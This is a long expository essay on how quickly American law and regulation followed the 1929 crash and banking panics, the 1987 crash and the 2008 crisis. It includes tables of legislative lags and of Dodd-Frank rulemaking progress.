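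The first banking panic began in Tennessee in November 1930. Caldwell and Company, the largest financial holding company in the South, had lost heavily on securities, and its leaders had covered the losses by draining cash from the firms they controlled. One of its main subsidiaries, the Bank of Tennessee, closed on 7 November, and hundreds of banks suspended business within weeks. On 11 December the Bank of United States, a private bank despite its name and the fourth-largest in New York City, closed too. Wicker, a historian of these panics, counts two more in 1931 and another in 1933.

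Nearly 16,000 banks had stayed out of the Federal Reserve System, and just over 8,000 were members. Richardson shows in *Banking Panics of 1930-31* that the nonmembers still kept most of their reserves in other banks, as country banks had in 1873. They also counted cheques in the post as reserves, so two banks could count the same money. The regional Reserve Banks disagreed about whether to help nonmembers. The Atlanta bank encouraged its members to lend to them and rushed cash to towns with bank runs, while the St Louis bank refused to help them at all. Hundreds of banks failed in the St Louis district as business there faltered, while the Atlanta district began to recover.

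### Hoover's loans without new rules

President Herbert Hoover first relied on the banks to help each other. In 1931 he asked them to put $500 million into a National Credit Corporation, which would lend to weak state banks, but Financial History (2023) reports that they supplied only 30 per cent of that sum. In January 1932 Congress created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation to lend public money instead. Engemann's *Banking Panics of 1931-33* reports that banks hesitated to borrow from it because the government would publish their names, and depositors might then withdraw their money.

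A second law, the Banking Act of 1932, followed on 27 February. It let the Reserve Banks lend to their members against more kinds of assets and use government bonds, as well as gold and business loans, to back the currency. The Federal Reserve had bought more than $1 billion of government bonds by June, and prices stopped falling that summer, according to *Banking Act of 1932* by Gou, Richardson and colleagues. The Federal Reserve then stopped buying on that scale, and bank failures rose again towards the end of the year.

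None of these measures changed what a bank had to do or who inspected it. Two serious proposals in Congress aimed to do so. Senator Carter Glass, who had helped write the Federal Reserve Act, wanted to unite the banks in one national system and keep them out of the securities business. Representative Henry Steagall, who spoke for small country banks, wanted the government to guarantee deposits. Each bill passed its sponsor's chamber but not the other, Steagall's in May 1932.

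The pressure to agree also eased. Francis Awalt, a federal bank regulator at the time, wrote in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* that bank failures peaked at 2,290 in 1931 and had levelled off by the autumn of 1932. Stock market leaders saw nothing to fix. Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, told senators that the exchange was "a perfect institution", according to the SEC Historical Society.

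### Pecora, the election and the bank holiday

Whitney was testifying in an inquiry that Hoover had requested because he suspected that speculators were deliberately driving share prices down. The Senate authorized it on 2 March 1932, 28 months after the crash. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*, the inquiry achieved little for eleven months because banks refused to hand over their records and witnesses dodged questions. In January 1933 the committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor, as its chief counsel.

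Pecora subpoenaed the records and began with Charles Mitchell, chairman of National City Bank, the country's second largest. The bank owned an affiliate, the National City Company, that sold shares and bonds to the public. Mitchell admitted that the bank had raised $50 million by selling its own stock and, without telling the buyers, moved the money to the affiliate to buy into the Cuban sugar industry, where the bank's loans had gone bad. He also admitted avoiding income tax for 1929, when he earned about $1.2 million, by selling shares to a relative at a loss, and he soon resigned.

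Kuttner (2026), who once investigated banks for the same Senate committee, gives Pecora much of the credit for the laws that followed. Benjamin Cohen, who advised Franklin Roosevelt on financial reform, said that after the hearings "Congress was ready to pass anything". James Landis, a main drafter of the securities laws, recalled that he and his colleagues had "built completely on his work". But Glass had proposed taking banks out of the securities business a year before Pecora was hired, and Roosevelt had promised to regulate securities in his 1932 campaign. The hearings probably did more to weaken opposition to the bills than to shape their contents. The committee's report came out in June 1934, after Congress had passed the main laws.

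The Democrats had won the presidency and the Senate in November 1932, consistent with Dagher's (2018) finding in *Regulatory Cycles* that governments usually lose power after financial crises. But Roosevelt could not take office until 4 March 1933, and uncertainty about his plans helped bring on the last and worst panic. Michigan closed its banks on 14 February after the troubled Detroit banks failed to get federal loans. Depositors elsewhere then withdrew money in case their own states did the same, and foreigners exchanged dollars for gold. On 1 March the New York Reserve Bank reported that its gold had fallen below the legal minimum. By inauguration day all twelve Reserve Banks had shut, and banks in 37 states had closed or limited withdrawals.

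Hoover would not close the remaining banks, and Roosevelt declined to commit himself before taking office. At one in the morning on 6 March, 36 hours after his inauguration, Roosevelt declared a national bank holiday. According to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, the proclamation drew on drafts that officials had prepared for Hoover.

Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, another Hoover-era draft, three days later. It gave the president control over which banks could reopen. Officials let sound banks reopen first, held weak ones for reorganization, and kept insolvent ones shut. The act also let the Reserve Banks issue currency against almost any sound bank asset. Silber argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that this amounted to insuring every deposit in the reopened banks, and that the public understood it that way. When banks began to reopen on 13 March, people queued to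 return their cash. About 4,000 banks never reopened.

### What each law did

The Emergency Banking Act ended the panic but left the ordinary rules of banking much as they were, so it counts as an emergency measure. Later laws made the lasting changes. The table gives the time to each law from three possible starting points, rounded to the nearest month.

| Law | Date | From the crash (28 October 1929) | From the first banking panic (7 November 1930) | From the bank holiday (6 March 1933) |
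|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking Act of 1932 | 27 February 1932 | 28 months | 16 months | before it |
| Emergency Banking Act | 9 March 1933 | 40 | 28 | 3 days |
| Securities Act | 27 May 1933 | 43 | 31 | 3 |
| Banking Act of 1933 | 16 June 1933 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Securities Exchange Act | 6 June 1934 | 55 | 43 | 15 |
| Banking Act of 1935 | 23 August 1935 | 70 | 58 | 30 |
| Investment Company Act | 22 August 1940 | 130 | 117 | 90 |

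The Securities Act required companies selling new shares or bonds to the public to file a statement with a federal agency describing their business and finances. The statement also had to disclose the fees of the underwriters, the investment banks that bought the issue to resell it, and any contracts between the company and its insiders. Buyers could sue if the statement was misleading. Much of this already existed in state law or in Britain's Companies Act of 1929. The filing requirement took effect two months after the act became law, a very short implementation lag.

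The Banking Act of 1933, often called the Glass-Steagall Act, combined the two stalled bills. Maues writes in *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)* that Steagall agreed to support Glass's bill once it included deposit insurance. Roosevelt threatened a veto over the insurance, and large banks objected that they would be subsidizing small ones. But after the bank holiday, the public strongly favoured the insurance. Glass, who had opposed deposit insurance for years, urged Roosevelt to accept it.

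A temporary federal fund insured each depositor for up to $2,500 from January 1934 and up to $5,000 from July. The act also gave firms one year to choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. J. P. Morgan's firm, which had done both as a private partnership, chose to keep taking deposits. The act banned interest on checking accounts because legislators thought competition for deposits pushed banks into risky loans. It also stopped member banks from lending to their own executives.

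The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended regulation from new securities to the trading of existing ones. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to oversee the stock exchanges, required public companies to file regular financial statements, and gave the Federal Reserve power to limit how much of a share's price a buyer could borrow. This law dealt most directly with the borrowing behind the boom, and it came four and a half years after the crash.

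The Banking Act of 1935 moved power over interest rates and bond purchases from the regional Reserve Banks to a board in Washington, and made the bond-buying committee's decisions binding on all twelve. That made it harder for one Reserve Bank to act independently, as St Louis had in 1930. Under the 1933 law, state banks had to meet the Federal Reserve's membership requirements by July 1936 to keep their deposit insurance, but Komai and Richardson report that the 1935 act exempted those with less than $1 million in deposits and gave larger ones until 1942. The act also set the permanent insurance limit at $5,000, replacing a more generous scheme from the 1933 act that Congress had postponed.

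The Investment Company Act of 1940 regulated funds that pool investors' money to buy securities. Many of these funds had collapsed in 1929, and in 1935 Congress asked the SEC to study them. The SEC and the fund managers then worked out the final terms of the act together, which surprised the senators handling the bill.

Michael Perino, Pecora's biographer, argues that the first bills passed with little effective opposition, while later ones met better organized lobbying and often came out weaker (Legal History Blog, *Perino on Financial Reform in the New Deal*, 2012). The concession to small banks in 1935 fits that view, although the U.S. Senate Historical Office describes opposition to the 1934 act as weak.

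### Choosing the trigger

The bank holiday is a poor starting point for measuring the lag, because it was itself an emergency measure. Starting there gives a lag of three months, which makes Congress look faster than it was. By March 1933 each half of the Banking Act had already passed one chamber, so Congress spent those three months finishing a bill it had been arguing over for more than a year.

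The crash and the panics are better treated as two crises because they had different victims and different main statutes. The Securities Act, which protected people who bought shares and bonds, came 43 months after the crash. The Banking Act of 1933, which protected depositors, came 31 months after the Bank of Tennessee failed. Treating 1929 to 1933 as a single crisis, as Romano does, would give one lag of 43 months. The two cases are not fully independent, since Caldwell failed partly because share prices had fallen, and the same Congress passed both laws within three weeks.

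Nearly all of both lags passed before Roosevelt took office. He signed the Securities Act 84 days after his inauguration and the Banking Act 104 days after it. The crash had come less than eight months into Hoover's four-year term. If it had come two years later, and voters had still replaced Hoover in 1932, the same laws might have followed in about 20 months. The 43-month lag therefore reflects the timing of elections as much as the difficulty of writing securities law.

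### Who deserved the blame

The legal scholar Paul Mahoney thinks these laws rested on a false account of the crash. In *Prepared Statement of Paul G. Mahoney*, written for a House committee, Mahoney (2015) argues that politicians in office during a crisis can blame either their own policies or bankers' misconduct, and they naturally blame the bankers. More regulation then appears to be the remedy. Because severe crashes are rare, another seldom follows soon, so the new law seems to have worked whatever it contains.

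Mahoney adds that leading firms accept the blame in public and shape the details of regulation in private. In the 1920s the old investment banks, such as J. P. Morgan and Kuhn, Loeb, bought new securities from companies and passed them to retail brokers, who were supposed to start selling at the same time and at a fixed price. Newer firms such as the National City Company sold directly to the public, encouraged brokers to compete, and had overtaken the old banks by 1928. The Securities Act made it illegal to publicize an issue before filing a registration statement, or to sell it before an official date that in practice required the lead underwriter's consent.

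The old houses had wanted this rule but could not enforce it by contract. Mahoney found that the underwriters' trade group was discussing early selling five years before the act, according to the University of Virginia School of Law, where he teaches. He estimates that the act raised the combined market share of the top five investment banks by 12 per cent.

The part about competition is persuasive, because the secrecy rules are hard to explain as protection for investors. The part about blame fits Glass, an architect of the Federal Reserve, better than Roosevelt, who was not in Washington in 1929 and had no federal record to defend. In VoxEU's *Is the New Deal in banking a guide for today?*, the economist Eugene White notes that later scholars mainly blamed the Federal Reserve for the Depression because it supplied too little money during the panics, yet the New Deal gave it more power and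 put the restrictions on the banks. White and other economists also found that securities sold by bank affiliates defaulted less often than those sold by independent investment banks, and that banks with affiliates were less likely to fail. Separating commercial from investment banking may therefore have removed some of the safer firms from the market.

Defenders of the laws reply that averages can hide serious fraud. *Prelude to Glass-Steagall* documents abusive selling at National City and Chase, two of the largest banks. Joel Seligman, a historian of the SEC, argues in *The Historical Need for a Mandatory Corporate Disclosure System* that even critics of the disclosure rules in the 1930s seldom doubted the need for compulsory disclosure and mostly complained that some provisions were too severe. He also thinks later critics have underestimated the evidence of fraud and the need for public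 confidence in the markets.

The statistical evidence partly supports the defenders. *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information* (Simon 1989) compared new share issues before and after the act and found that investors made smaller errors in valuing them afterwards. Some of that improvement may have come from riskier companies no longer selling shares to the public, which would protect investors but also deprive some firms of money. Mahoney himself considers the disclosure of fees and insiders' interests an improvement, but thinks Congress should have stopped there.

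His point about rare events works less well for the banking law. Nearly 10,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Century of Change* (2000), but hundreds had also failed every year during the prosperous 1920s. After 1933 the number dropped close to zero and stayed low for decades, whereas a return to normal would have meant hundreds of failures a year. Deposit insurance does not explain the whole drop, because the bank holiday had already closed thousands of the weakest banks and the Federal Reserve had new powers to lend. White also argues that the insurance eventually encouraged bank executives to take more risks, as Glass and Roosevelt had feared in 1933.

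## The crash of 1987: exchange rules in a year, a modest law in three

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent, far more than on either of the two worst days of 1929. The stock exchanges adopted new rules for halting trading a year later, and Congress passed a modest law after three years. The official inquiry recommended a single agency to handle problems that crossed the stock and futures markets, but Congress never created one.

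### How the selling fed on itself

The fall began the previous Wednesday, when the government announced a larger trade deficit than investors had expected and members of a House committee proposed ending tax breaks for company takeovers. The Dow lost more than 250 points in three days. President Ronald Reagan later set up an inquiry under Nicholas Brady, a former senator. Its report, known as the Brady report, blamed much of what followed the initial fall on the way two trading strategies interacted (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

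The first strategy was portfolio insurance, in which pension funds and other large investors used computer models to decide how much to hold in shares at each market level, and sold as prices fell. Under a typical model, a 10 per cent drop meant selling more than 20 per cent of the portfolio. Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures rather than the shares themselves, because futures were cheaper to trade. An index future is a contract whose price follows a basket of shares, such as the 500 large companies in the S&P 500 index, so a fund that sells futures gains on them when its shares lose value.

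Heavy selling pushed futures below the price of the underlying shares, and traders using the second strategy, index arbitrage, could profit from the gap. If the shares in the index cost $300 and the future cost $295, an arbitrageur could sell the shares, buy the future and keep roughly $5, because the two prices had to meet when the contract expired. Arbitrageurs did this in bulk through the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system, and their sales lowered share prices. Portfolio insurers then had to sell more futures, and the cycle started again.

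Investors had $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in portfolio insurance. Under their models, they should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday's close, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

On Monday the futures market opened on time, but many shares did not start trading for an hour because there were too few buyers. The published indexes still used Friday's prices for those shares, so futures looked cheaper relative to shares than they were. Arbitrageurs placed orders to sell shares and got much less than they expected. One large investor sold 13 batches of shares of nearly $100 million each. At about two in the afternoon, delays in the order system drove many arbitrageurs out of the market. With fewer of them buying futures, futures prices fell far below share prices.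 Potential buyers of shares took this as a sign that shares would fall further and stayed away. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes.

Portfolio insurers made more than 40 per cent of the day's futures sales, excluding sales by the exchange's own floor traders. But Carlson (2006), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, shows that regulators and exchanges disagreed about how much this mattered. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most index futures traded, concluded the strategy contributed significantly but could not explain the size of the crash. The acting head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that supervised futures, said its trading data did not fit the supposed selling cycle. Both had an interest in defending futures. Still, London's market had fallen 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York opened, so the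 American cycle probably deepened and sped up a fall that would have happened anyway.

### The Federal Reserve's phone calls

By Tuesday morning the greatest danger was that firms would be unable to pay each other. Futures traders settle their gains and losses every day through a clearinghouse, which guarantees the trades and collects from the losers before it pays the winners. After the crash the demands for payment, known as margin calls, were about ten times their usual size. Even a firm whose gains matched its losses had to borrow until it was paid, and banks were nervous about lending to anyone in the securities business.

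Before the markets opened, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply cash to the financial system. It also bought government securities, which helped push the overnight interest rate between banks from over 7.5 per cent to about 7 per cent. Officials of the New York Reserve Bank called the heads of the big banks and urged them to keep lending. Citicorp's chairman said that after one of these calls his bank's loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion, compared with a normal $200 million to $400 million. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* quotes Ben Bernanke's argument that these loans must have been unprofitable for the banks, since otherwise the Federal Reserve would not have needed to persuade them.

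On Tuesday, two investment banks waited until the afternoon for about $1.5 billion that the Chicago clearinghouse owed them, and the delay fed false rumours that the clearinghouse was insolvent. At one point futures prices implied a Dow of about 1,400, against Monday's close of 1,738. Then large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares, and the Dow closed about 100 points up.

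No deep recession followed the crash, and the American economy grew by about 4 per cent in 1988. The Federal Reserve deserves some of the credit, and the New Statesman (2007) recalled that central banks won wide praise for protecting the monetary system. But the Fed had also lent quickly in 1929, and that did not prevent the later banking panics. No such panics followed the 1987 crash, when federal insurance protected most depositors. Shareholders had also lost less than the headlines suggested, because the crash mostly wiped out gains less than a year old. The Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000 in late 1987, a little above its level at the end of 1986.

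### Trading halts within a year

Reagan gave Brady's task force 60 days, and it reported on 8 January 1988, less than three months after the crash. It argued that shares, share options and index futures were one market, though they had separate regulators, clearinghouses and rules on borrowing. On 18 March, according to the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan called for further, closely coordinated work and set up a Working Group on Financial Markets to do it. Its members were the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

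In May the group proposed coordinated trading halts, known as circuit breakers. If the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, all the stock, options and index futures markets would stop trading for an hour, and if it fell 400 points, for two hours. On Black Monday this rule would have closed the markets before two o'clock.

The crash itself gave a reason to fix the terms of trading halts in advance. Just after one o'clock that Monday, news broke that the SEC's chairman, David Ruder, was interested in discussing a brief halt with the New York exchange. Carlson reports that some traders sold at once because they feared being unable to sell later. A halt on known terms would avoid such surprises and give buyers time to assemble. But it might also encourage people to sell faster as the Dow approached the threshold. The events of 20 October don't clearly support either side. Shares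 rallied after the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in options and futures, then fell again when futures trading resumed.

The New York exchange filed its version of the rule in September 1988. The SEC approved circuit breakers for the main stock and options markets on 18 October (SEC, 1988), and they took effect two days later, a year and a day after the crash. An earlier rule had barred arbitrageurs from the automated order system after the Dow moved 50 points, but the SEC's staff found it largely ineffective because firms sent their orders to the exchange by hand.

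The exchanges could move quickly because they wanted the changes and the SEC already had the power to approve their rules without waiting for Congress. By the first anniversary, the New York exchange had expanded its computer systems to handle 600 million shares in a day and required more capital from its specialists, the dealers responsible for keeping trade in particular shares orderly. These measures changed how the markets worked two years before the law did, though none of them counts as a main statute.

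### The regulator that Congress never created

Circuit breakers were one of the Brady report's five recommendations. The others fared worse.

| Recommendation | Outcome | Months from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | In force from October 1988 | 12 |
| A single clearing system | The Market Reform Act told the SEC to promote links between clearing systems | 36 |
| Consistent limits on borrowing | Congress gave the Federal Reserve power over index futures margins in 1992, and it delegated the job to the CFTC | 60 |
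| Records of who trades across markets | The SEC required large traders in shares and options to register, but the rule did not cover futures | 289 |
| One agency for issues that cross markets | Never adopted | None |

The task force thought the Federal Reserve was well qualified to be the single agency, because it ends up dealing with market crises and understands the whole financial system. But the task force acknowledged that investors might take more risks if they expected a rescue, and said it had too little time to make a firm recommendation. It doubted that a committee like the Working Group Reagan later created would work, because responsibility would be unclear and decisions slow in a crisis.

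The group's members soon disagreed about margins, the deposits investors must put down when they borrow to buy shares or trade futures. *The Position of the Working Group Members on Margin Authority*, a Senate staff memo (Johnson, 1988), records that all of them thought existing margins were high enough to protect against defaults. Only Ruder wanted to raise futures margins to calm the market.

Brady became Treasury secretary in September 1988, and in 1990 the administration sent Congress a bill to move index futures from the CFTC to the SEC. The bill departed from the Brady report, which had warned that the SEC's expertise lay in individual markets. Robert Glauber, who had directed the task force's staff and was now a Treasury official, told senators in his *Statement of The Honorable Robert R. Glauber* (1990) that without reform, minor events would be more likely to set off major disruptions.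 Supporters of change were also divided. Some wanted to move every financial future to the SEC, and others wanted to merge the two agencies.

The CFTC opposed all three plans. In testimony that May, the CFTC (1990) argued that stock markets raise capital while futures markets shift risk, and that redrawing the boundary would solve none of the markets' real problems. A CFTC summary from the same month, *Executive Summary of Comments*, called the idea "jurisdictional gerrymandering" and warned that merging the agencies could slow innovation. The objection had some merit, since a merger would not by itself have stopped portfolio insurers from all selling at once. But it did not answer the task force's point that nobody could see a firm's risks across both markets.

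Congress had its own reasons to leave the boundary alone. Because futures began with farm products, the agriculture committees oversaw the CFTC, while the Senate Banking Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee oversaw the SEC. When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, it gave the agency exclusive control over most futures, including the financial kinds that were about to multiply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. Moving index futures to the SEC would have taken a growing industry away from the agriculture committees, whose consent the bill was likely to need.

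The urgency had also gone. The Dow regained its 1987 peak in August 1989, before the administration had sent its bill to Congress. When President George H. W. Bush signed the Market Reform Act, he urged Congress to pass the futures bill as well (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), but it did not.

### The Market Reform Act

The SEC sent Congress draft legislation on market stability in July 1988, and senators introduced a bill in March 1989. Bush signed the Market Reform Act on 16 October 1990, three days before the crash's third anniversary. According to *Enrolled Bill H.R. 3657* (1990), a White House memo from the Office of Management and Budget, the act let the SEC issue emergency orders lasting up to ten business days in a major disruption. It also let the SEC require brokers to report on risks in their parent companies and affiliates, many of which no financial regulator supervised.

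The most disputed clause let the SEC restrict trading practices that had made past volatility much worse. The Treasury had objected that the clause could "shut down program trading", the computer-driven buying and selling of large baskets of shares. The president's economic advisers thought banning it would remove buyers and sellers just when the market most needed them. Congress narrowed the clause, and the administration accepted the narrower version.

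Both chambers passed the Market Reform Act by voice vote, and the CFTC had no objection. The act mostly strengthened the SEC's authority over markets it already supervised and took none from the CFTC, which fits the explanation that the other bill failed because of jurisdiction.

The act counts as the main statute, with a lag of 36 months, though it changed much less than the laws of 1933 and 1934. Besides the crash, the House committee's report cited a sharp fall in share prices in October 1989 and the failure of Drexel Burnham Lambert, a large securities firm, in 1990. These events may have helped the bill pass, but the SEC had drafted legislation before either, and Bush traced many of the act's measures to the Brady report.

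### A power unused for two decades

After the crash, officials struggled to work out who had sold what, and when. The act therefore let the SEC require large traders to identify themselves and brokers to keep records of their trades. The SEC did not adopt a rule using this power until 2011 (*Large Trader Reporting*).

The SEC's first proposed rule, in August 1991, would have covered anyone who traded 100,000 shares or $4 million worth in a day. Commenters complained about the definition, the cost and the duty to supervise compliance. A second version in 1994 raised the thresholds, but the SEC adopted neither. In 2001 the SEC improved its existing system for requesting trading records from brokers, but the records still did not show the time of a trade or identify the trader consistently across brokers.

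The third proposal came in April 2010. By most estimates, high-speed trading firms then accounted for at least half of share trading, and the SEC could not easily track them. The flash crash, a sudden plunge and recovery in share prices, came on 6 May, too late to have prompted the proposal, but the SEC cited it as a further reason for the rule. The SEC adopted the rule on 26 July 2011, nearly 21 years after Congress had allowed it. It covered anyone who traded 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month.

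Large traders had to register from 1 December 2011, and brokers had until 30 April 2012 to start keeping the records. The implementation lag for this part of the act was 258 months, seven times as long as the wait for the act itself. Congress had authorized the reporting system without setting a deadline, so the SEC broke no law by leaving the power unused. The act's emergency powers needed no further rule.

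## The crisis of 2008: a law in 22 months, rules over more than a decade

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, about half the time it took to pass a securities law after the crash of 1929. Implementation took far longer. Agencies needed about three and a half years to finish half the rules the act required, and in December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing to vote on the last international standards that came out of the crisis.

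### From Northern Rock to Lehman

American house prices roughly doubled between 1997 and 2006 and then fell. Lenders had made many subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, and investors around the world held securities backed by them. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas announced that it could no longer sell the assets in three of its funds, according to McBride's timeline *The U.S. Financial Crisis*. Banks then became wary of lending to each other because nobody knew who held the bad securities.

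The British mortgage lender Northern Rock depended on such lending. It got only about a quarter of its funding from ordinary depositors and borrowed most of the rest from banks and investors, who now stopped lending. On 14 September 2007 the authorities announced that the Bank of England would lend to it, and depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. They had good reason to, because British deposit insurance covered the first £2,000 in full but only 90 per cent of the next £33,000. A saver with £35,000 could lose £3,300 if the bank failed. The queues ended after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits on 17 September.

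Bear Stearns, an American investment bank without ordinary depositors, paid for its holdings with short-term loans that lenders could decline to renew. On 14 March 2008 the New York Reserve Bank gave it an emergency loan, and two days later JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it with $30 billion of Federal Reserve financing. When Lehman Brothers ran into the same trouble in September, officials let it fail. McBride reports that they feared a rescue would encourage recklessness, and some later argued that they also lacked the legal power to lend to it. Lehman filed for the largest bankruptcy in American history on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), the country's largest insurer, to stop it from failing.

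The Dodd-Frank Act came 34 months after Northern Rock, 28 after Bear Stearns and 22 after Lehman. Lehman is the best trigger for the United States, because the general panic began with its failure, but it gives the shortest lag. Northern Rock is the better trigger for Britain, whose government was already drafting a banking law when Lehman failed.

Congress had also passed one relevant law before Lehman failed. On 30 July 2008, less than five months after Bear Stearns collapsed, it created a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages. The regulator took control of both in September. The law does not count here as the main statute, because legislators had been arguing over the two companies for years and it did not change the rules for banks.

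### A rescue in 18 days, a reform in 22 months

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets from financial firms. The House rejected the first bill on 29 September, and the Dow fell nearly 7 per cent that day. The House passed a revised version on 3 October, and President George W. Bush signed it within hours, 18 days after Lehman's failure. The law also raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000. In November Paulson dropped the plan to buy troubled assets, and the Treasury used much of the money to buy shares in banks instead. By the end of 2014 the government had paid out $426 billion and recovered $441 billion.

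Like the reopening of the banks in 1933, the rescue was an emergency measure. In the spring of 2009, regulators used powers they already had to run the first stress test, which estimated how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. Ten of the nineteen firms tested had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. Capital is the money a bank has from its owners rather than its lenders, and it absorbs losses first.

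Barack Obama took office in January 2009, and the Treasury proposed a reform that June. The House passed a bill in December 2009, the Senate passed its own in May 2010, and Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010. The official inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in May 2009, reported six months after the act became law, too late to shape it. This sequence fits Romano's complaint about legislating before anyone understands the crisis. The commission blamed more than 30 years of deregulation and reliance on firms to police themselves. "The sentries were not at their posts," it wrote, in a passage that Americans for Financial Reform (2025), a coalition that defends the act, still quotes.

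The act created a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to oversee mortgages, credit cards and other loans, and a council of regulators to watch for risks that no single agency could see. It let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) seize and wind down any kind of large financial firm, a power officials lacked when Lehman failed. It also put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, with regular stress tests.

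As usual, Congress left most of the details to the agencies. For instance, it told them to ban banks from trading for their own profit, but the agencies had to decide how an examiner would recognize such a trade.

### How many rules, and how late

The law firm Davis Polk regularly published counts of the rules that the act required. *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (InvestmentNews, 2011) reported the firm's projection that agencies would have finished 49 of about 400 rules by the act's first anniversary. The later rows below come from Davis Polk's reports for 2012, 2013, 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017. A missed deadline is one that had passed without a final rule.

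| Date | Rules required | Final | Share final | Deadlines passed | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | about 400 | 49 | 12% | not given | 131 |
| July 2012 | 398 | 123 | 31% | 221 | 136 |
| July 2013 | 398 | 158 | 40% | 279 | 172 |
| July 2014 | 398 | 208 | 52% | 280 | 127 |
| October 2015 | 390 | 249 | 64% | 271 | 78 |
| July 2016 | 390 | 274 | 70% | 271 | 61 |
| July 2017 | 390 | 280 | 72% | not given | not given |

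Agencies passed the halfway mark between July 2013 and early February 2014. Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report March 3, 2014* lists 205 final rules, four of them new that month, so there were 201 a month earlier. Agencies therefore reached the halfway mark at most 65 months after Lehman's collapse and 42 months after the act.

These totals depend heavily on the method of counting. The act doesn't list the rules it requires, and Davis Polk calls counting them "more of an art than a science". If a section required five agencies to write a rule together, Davis Polk counted five requirements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 236 provisions that required rules and found that about 48 per cent had final ones in December 2012. Within two months, Davis Polk put the share at 37 per cent. The auditors also noted that companies did not yet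 have to comply with some of the final rules, so both figures overstate how much was in force.

Critics disagreed about the cause of the delay. Katz (2013), in *Dodd-Frank*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the backlog showed the law was unworkable. The consumer group Public Citizen blamed "industry-captured regulators" and members of Congress who wanted Wall Street's donations, according to Common Dreams (2015). Neither explanation accounts for the differences between agencies, which all worked under the same act and faced determined lobbying. By July 2014 the CFTC had finished 50 of its 60 rules, the bank regulators 70 of 135, and the SEC 42 of 95, according to *Dodd-Frank by the numbers*, from Dodd Frank Update. Part of the reason is probably that the CFTC's rules mostly concerned one subject.

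Rulemaking then nearly stopped. In the year to July 2017, as President Donald Trump's administration took over promising to dismantle the act, agencies met only six more requirements. By then they had published 26,430 pages of proposed and final rules. Some of the remaining requirements are still years from taking effect. One section of the act makes lenders report data on their loans to small businesses, and Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Current Proposed and Final Rules* gives the compliance date as 1 January 2028.

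### Trading, swaps and bonuses

The Volcker rule bans banks from proprietary trading, or buying and selling securities for their own profit, but still lets them buy securities to serve customers. A bank may buy $50 million of bonds from a pension fund that wants to sell them and resell them the next week, but it may not buy the same bonds because it expects their price to rise. The two purchases look identical on the day, and five agencies took until December 2013 to agree on how to tell them apart. Most banks had to comply from 21 July 2015, five years after the act.

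Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker Rule in 2018. Regulators simplified the rule in 2019 and loosened its limits on investing in funds in 2020, but it still applies to larger banks. The reference site PolicyRisk lists exemptions for market-making, underwriting, hedging and trading in government securities.

The act's rules on derivatives addressed what had gone wrong at AIG. AIG had sold huge numbers of credit default swaps, in which the seller, for a fee, promises to cover the buyer's loss if a borrower defaults. A law passed in 2000 had exempted these privately traded contracts from almost all regulation, as Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr recalls in *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* (2025). AIG had set aside little money to meet its promises, and when credit agencies downgraded it, its customers demanded collateral that it didn't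 have.

Dodd-Frank requires firms to pass standard swaps through a clearinghouse, as futures traders already did in 1987. Clearing involves daily payments, which keep a loss from building up unseen for months. It would not have covered all of AIG's contracts, because many were on custom-made mortgage securities that clearinghouses do not handle. For contracts like these, regulators wrote separate rules on the collateral the two sides must exchange, and phased them in until September 2022.

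Congress divided swaps between the CFTC and the SEC along much the same boundary it had declined to move after the 1987 crash. The CFTC got most swaps and required the most active firms to clear common types from 11 March 2013, 32 months after the act, a requirement that remains in force. The SEC got swaps tied to a single company's shares or debt. In *Dodd-Frank's 10th Anniversary* (2020), the law firm BCLP listed eight of the SEC's swap rules as still only proposals. Dealers in these swaps did not have to start registering with the SEC until late 2021, more than 11 years after the act.

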